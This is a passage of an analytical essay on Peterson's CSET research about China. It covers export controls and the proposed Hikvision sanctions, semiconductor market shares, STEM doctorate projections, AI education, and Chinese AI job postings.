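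China had thousands of surveillance companies, too many for the department to list. She and Millward had therefore proposed a public register of abuses in Xinjiang, modelled partly on California's list of toxic chemicals, to help officials choose their targets. They also wanted the government to publish what it knew about Chinese companies' suppliers. In September 2022 Peterson also asked for a public report on whether the Entity List was working, because "on the surface it doesn't look like" it was. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist on the same panel, was more sceptical of export controls in general. She thought companies were evading most of them and that the controls could hurt American industry.

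Later evidence supports Peterson's doubts, but it also points to cloud computing, a route she had given less attention, as she had written mainly about chips and hard drives. Cota, Elkins and colleagues write in *China's Technogenocide*, a student report for the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, that as of December 2025 US export controls did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent the power of chips that it was not allowed to buy. They also write that Amazon's cloud business was still working with Hikvision and Dahua on surveillance technology outside China, and that Microsoft's was doing so with Hikvision. The Commerce Department had listed both camera makers six years earlier.

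### The case for sanctioning Hikvision

In May 2022 the press reported that the Biden administration was considering much tougher measures against Hikvision under the Global Magnitsky Act. The Treasury uses this law to punish foreigners for serious human rights abuses or corruption. It can freeze their assets in the United States, forbid Americans to do business with them and shut them out of the American financial system. Hikvision would have been the first Chinese technology company to face such sanctions.

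Peterson (2022) supported the idea the following month in *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision*, an opinion piece in *The National Interest*. In 2017 alone, Hikvision won five projects in Xinjiang worth $293 million. Its cameras monitored internment camps inside and out, and it helped build the IJOP, which its state-owned parent company oversaw.

Peterson argued that earlier Magnitsky sanctions on Xinjiang officials and agencies had been largely symbolic, because the officials may have had little to do with the United States and the agencies kept running the camps. Hikvision had more to lose, since it earned 27 percent of its revenue abroad. According to *Is the U.S. Ready to Escalate Technological Competition with China?* in The National Interest, the company's shares lost more than 20 percent of their value, or about $15 billion, after the first report of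 possible sanctions.

Others thought the sanctions too dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* (2022) warned of unpredictable consequences for the United States and the world. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official quoted in Reuters' *U.S. considers imposing sanctions on China's Hikvision* (2022), had expected the government to save them for a more active conflict with China. Peterson accepted that the sanctions would increase tension, but thought the lack of progress in Xinjiang justified them.

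Peterson's own figures suggest that the sanctions were unlikely to reduce surveillance in Xinjiang by themselves, though they would have punished Hikvision and perhaps deterred other companies. Hikvision earned 73 percent of its revenue inside China, where it could probably go on selling to the police. If it could not, she acknowledged, other Chinese companies might take its place in Xinjiang, and she named six that also offered software for detecting Uyghurs. She wanted Washington to warn them that they could be sanctioned too.

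According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Ask Biden Admin to Sanction Hikvision* (2023), the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee were still asking the administration for Magnitsky sanctions on Hikvision in March 2023. They gave President Biden 120 days to say whether Hikvision met the criteria. The company was working with Amazon and Microsoft in late 2025, which the sanctions would have made illegal, so they had probably not been imposed by then. Hikvision's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

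Peterson had more success with a related proposal. In 2020 she and Millward asked Congress to stop Chinese surveillance companies from selling their technology in the United States, where the existing ban covered only government customers. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 partly did this by requiring the Federal Communications Commission to stop approving new equipment from Hikvision and several other Chinese companies.

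## Talent, education and semiconductors: her other research of 2019 to 2023

Export controls become much less effective once China can make the restricted technology itself, which depends on its chip industry and its engineers. Peterson studied both, usually as part of a CSET team. In *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise (2023) warned that cutting off American technology might do little to limit China's AI ambitions if China could train and keep the people who build its surveillance and military systems.

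### Chinese scientists abroad

At the end of December 2019, Peterson and Remco Zwetsloot published the article "The US-China Tech Wars: China's Immigration Disadvantage" on The Diplomat's *China Power* blog. The Diplomat said it was about how the United States could keep its technological lead "despite its demographic deficit". China has about four times as many people, but the United States can also draw on talent from other countries, including China.

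Peterson (2023) later summarised the main finding in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. China had spent two decades trying to bring its experts home, but they tended to stay abroad or return only part-time, mostly because they were wary of Chinese workplace politics. She added that 91 percent of top Chinese students with American AI doctorates were still in the United States five years after graduating. That figure comes from a December 2019 CSET report, so it covers students who graduated by about 2014, and later graduates may have chosen differently.

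She also cited a study in *Science* of the Youth Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese programme for recruiting scientists from abroad. The scientists who returned were very capable and became more productive because of better access to money and research resources. However, the top scientists who turned the programme down outperformed them.

### The semiconductor supply chain

In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) estimated how much of the world's chip industry each country controlled. Peterson was the third author. CSET's web page for the paper credits only Khan, but the paper names all three.

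Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings. Engineers design the circuits with specialised software. A factory then builds them up in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. Finally, workers cut the wafer into chips, then test and package them.

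The authors first estimated how much each segment contributed to the industry's total value, and then each country's share of that segment. These are their estimates for the United States and China, based mainly on 2019 data:

| Segment | Share of industry value | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 14% |
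| Fabrication equipment | 14.9% | 44% | 1% |
| Assembly and testing equipment | 2.4% | 23% | 9% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | under 1% |
| Reusable design components | 0.9% | 52% | 2% |
| **Whole industry** | **100%** | **39%** | **6%** |

To calculate each country's total, the authors multiplied the country's share of each segment by the segment's value and added the results. Fabrication, for example, accounted for 2.7 of China's 6 percentage points. American allies in Europe and East Asia, together with Taiwan, contributed 53 percent.

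The small segments can be important despite their low value. China had almost no design software industry and could not make the most advanced lithography machines, so the United States and its allies could block its progress by withholding either the software or the machines. Khan and colleagues called such items "chokepoints".

The authors assigned each company to the country of its headquarters, so a chip that an American company made in China counted as American. This is a reasonable way to measure who controls the technology, but it understates how much production happens in China. The data are from 2019 and are a poor guide to China's present position, especially as the authors thought the country was advancing quickly in many segments.

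Peterson also co-wrote a companion paper, *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which recommended ways to preserve the American and allied lead. According to CSET's summary, China was trying to depend less on foreign chips by building its own factories, but was equipping them with American, Japanese and Dutch machines.

### Counting doctorates

Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021), in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, used official data from both countries to compare the number of doctorates awarded in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Peterson was the fourth of six authors. China had overtaken the United States by 2007, and in 2019 it awarded 49,498 STEM doctorates, compared with 33,759 in the United States. Zwetsloot and colleagues projected that by 2025 China would award 77,179 a year and the United States 39,959.

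The Chinese projection is based on the finding that about 93 people graduated from Chinese STEM doctoral programmes for every 100 who had entered six years earlier. In 2019, 83,134 people entered, which would produce just over 77,000 graduates in 2025. The United States does not publish equivalent entry figures, so the authors assumed that its number of graduates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, in line with recent enrolment.

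The size of the gap depends on who is counted. If the social sciences are included, the United States was still ahead in 2019, by 43,398 to 41,890. If foreign students at American universities are excluded, China's projected lead in 2025 is more than three to one. But excluding them makes the United States look weaker than it is, because most stay after graduating. The paper cited evidence that at least 75 percent had historically remained for ten years or more.

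They also argued that the quality of Chinese doctorates was rising, partly because about 65 percent of the growth in new doctoral students between 2015 and 2019 came from universities run by the central government, which are generally better. But those universities produced 79 percent of all doctoral graduates in 2019, so the weaker universities must have been growing faster.

Zwetsloot and colleagues projected that China would award 55,396 STEM doctorates in 2022 and the United States 36,728. According to *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, the two countries awarded about 50,970 and 33,820. Both projections were about 9 percent too high, assuming the two sources define STEM in the same way, but the projected ratio of 1.5 to one was almost exactly right. This was an easy test because Zwetsloot and colleagues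 expected the steepest growth after 2022, when the much larger intakes of 2017 to 2019 would graduate. It is unconfirmed whether China reached the projected 77,000 doctorates in 2025.

### AI education in two school systems

*AI Education in China and the United States* (2021), which Peterson wrote as lead author with her CSET colleagues Kayla Goode and Diana Gehlhaus, compared how the two countries taught AI from primary school to the doctorate. They used Chinese education plans and official statistics, and American material from state education departments, companies and non-profit groups. They warned that the two countries often define their data differently, which makes exact comparison difficult.

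China could introduce AI education by decree. The Ministry of Education made AI part of a compulsory technology course for students entering high school from autumn 2018. It then created a standard undergraduate AI major, which it approved at 35 universities in 2019, 180 more in 2020 and another 130 in 2021, or 345 in all. At least 34 universities had also opened AI institutes.

Companies helped write the lessons. SenseTime, the facial recognition company on the US Entity List, co-produced a textbook that more than 100 schools were trying out, and was training over 900 teachers to use it. The book did not discuss data privacy or censorship. American companies also took part. Microsoft's research arm in Asia said its seminars had helped 300 Chinese colleges and universities, and it worked on an AI course with Beihang University, which does defence research.

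No American authority could impose a curriculum in this way. Only 47 percent of public high schools taught even computer science, ranging from 19 percent in Minnesota to 89 percent in Arkansas. Most universities offered AI as a specialisation within a computer science degree. Peterson and colleagues thought this freedom encouraged experiments but made it hard to tell which ones worked and to spread the successful ones to poorer districts.

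The Chinese numbers show how many universities had permission to teach AI, but not how many taught it well. The authors recognised this and feared that universities would put together "shoddy" courses to join an "AI gold rush". Rural schools lacked equipment and trained teachers, and China's household registration system made it hard for rural children to continue past the compulsory years. But the authors went too far in calling AI "the country's most studied field". Their evidence was that more universities had added AI than any other new major, which does not show how many students chose it.

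The paper also treats AI mainly as a subject for schools to teach. *Creative patterns in the age of AI*, a later Brookings essay, discusses how AI is changing education itself, and with it the strengths and weaknesses of both systems.

Peterson and colleagues left recommendations for American schools to another CSET report. Goode and Peterson offered some in *The US can compete with China in AI education*, an opinion piece for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. They wanted a White House office to coordinate AI education across the country, and Congress to pay for teacher training and practical AI lessons. They cited Rhode Island as a success because the number of advanced computer science exams taken there had risen 17-fold since 2016. They acknowledged that only a small fraction of students took these exams. The exams were also in computer science, which Goode and Peterson distinguished from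 AI.

### The 2023 testimony

Peterson updated these findings when she testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 24 February 2023. By 2022, 440 universities had approval to offer the AI major, including all of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities whose main purpose is to support defence research. But most of the 95 universities added that year were lower-tier, and several were rural vocational colleges.

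She told the commission that China had exceeded its target of 50 AI institutes by 2020. She had counted 18 research institutes and 36 AI colleges, but this was a running count reported in 2023, so it does not show that China met the deadline. China had also aimed for 100 majors combining AI with another subject, such as biology or law. Peterson thought it might have exceeded this target too, but said she did not know how many of the 440 universities took that approach.

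China's shortage of AI workers was the main evidence that it still had a problem. In 2020 its labour ministry reported a gap of more than 5 million AI workers, with one qualified person for every ten openings. A centre under the industry ministry, using data partly from a job website, found only 0.09 candidates per opening for computer vision engineers and 0.08 for speech engineers. Peterson found this striking because Chinese companies were prominent in facial and voice recognition. The first students in the new AI major would not graduate until that spring, so she could not yet say whether it would reduce the shortage.

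She made four recommendations:

- Secondary schools should teach AI as well as computer science, and bring in experts from industry.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should work with industry on standards for AI qualifications.
- The federal government should hire people for AI jobs on the basis of certificates and examples of their work.
- Congress should give more money to a National Science Foundation programme that interests schoolchildren in technology careers.

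None of these deals with immigration, although her testimony described keeping foreign graduates as a core American strength. The hearing was about education and training, which may explain the omission.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who spoke on an earlier panel, saw less need for change. He thought the United States should keep its lead even with its existing policies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's unequal education system holding back its economy despite ambitions*. Peterson's figures on foreign graduates partly support this view, but they also suggest the lead depends on those graduates continuing to stay.

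### Where Chinese employers wanted AI workers

CSET also measured demand directly. With AMPLYFI, a British machine learning company, it collected 6.8 million job advertisements from four Chinese job boards between April and July 2021. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022) reported the first results. Peterson was the last of its six authors.

They classified more than 30 percent of the advertisements as AI-related. That is a very high figure, but their definition included anyone who could work on an AI product with a little training, such as web developers, compliance officers and purchasing agents. CSET has warned in another report that counting by occupation can overestimate the AI workforce.

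Peterson led the follow-up paper in November 2023, with Ngor Luong and Jacob Feldgoise, and used a much narrower measure. They searched the 955,000 advertisements for technical occupations for AI terms, which left 58,229, or less than 1 percent of the original collection. This is far below the labour ministry's gap of 5 million. The advertisements came from only four websites over a few months, so they do not disprove the ministry's figure, but the ministry also counted people who only operate or maintain AI systems.

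Peterson and her colleagues then mapped the jobs by the location given in each advertisement. About 78 percent were in three regions: 41 percent around Shanghai in the Yangtze River Delta, 29 percent in the Pearl River Delta in the south, and 9 percent in and around Beijing. Universities were more spread out. Shandong province had the most AI degree programmes, 33, but ranked only ninth for jobs, with 1,048. Henan had 24 programmes and just 392 jobs. The researchers suggested that graduates from these provinces might have to move to find suitable work.

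In her testimony, Peterson said that forthcoming CSET research showed the Chinese military and defence-affiliated universities "actively seeking" AI talent on job boards. The published research found only 79 jobs advertised by nine of these universities and two by the military itself, both at a research institute in Nanjing that develops drones. The authors concluded that the military probably did most of its recruiting elsewhere.

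They found many more jobs with a possible link to surveillance. Of the 58,229 advertisements, 2,877 contained at least one term from a list of surveillance techniques and programmes. Facial recognition appeared in 1,057 and speech recognition in 708, but both have ordinary commercial uses. Another 887 mentioned "feature extraction", a routine step in many kinds of machine learning. Peterson and her co-authors therefore did not claim that the employers were involved in state surveillance. Only 58 advertisements named a national programme: 44 mentioned Safe Cities, 12 Sharp Eyes and two Skynet.

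The surveillance-related jobs were concentrated in the same regions as China's surveillance companies, but so were AI jobs in general. Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, had a third of the surveillance-related jobs, only slightly more than the Pearl River Delta's 29 percent share of all AI jobs.

Peterson and colleagues left research on specific employers to others. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* describes a newer study that used a far smaller sample to investigate the strategies of particular companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.
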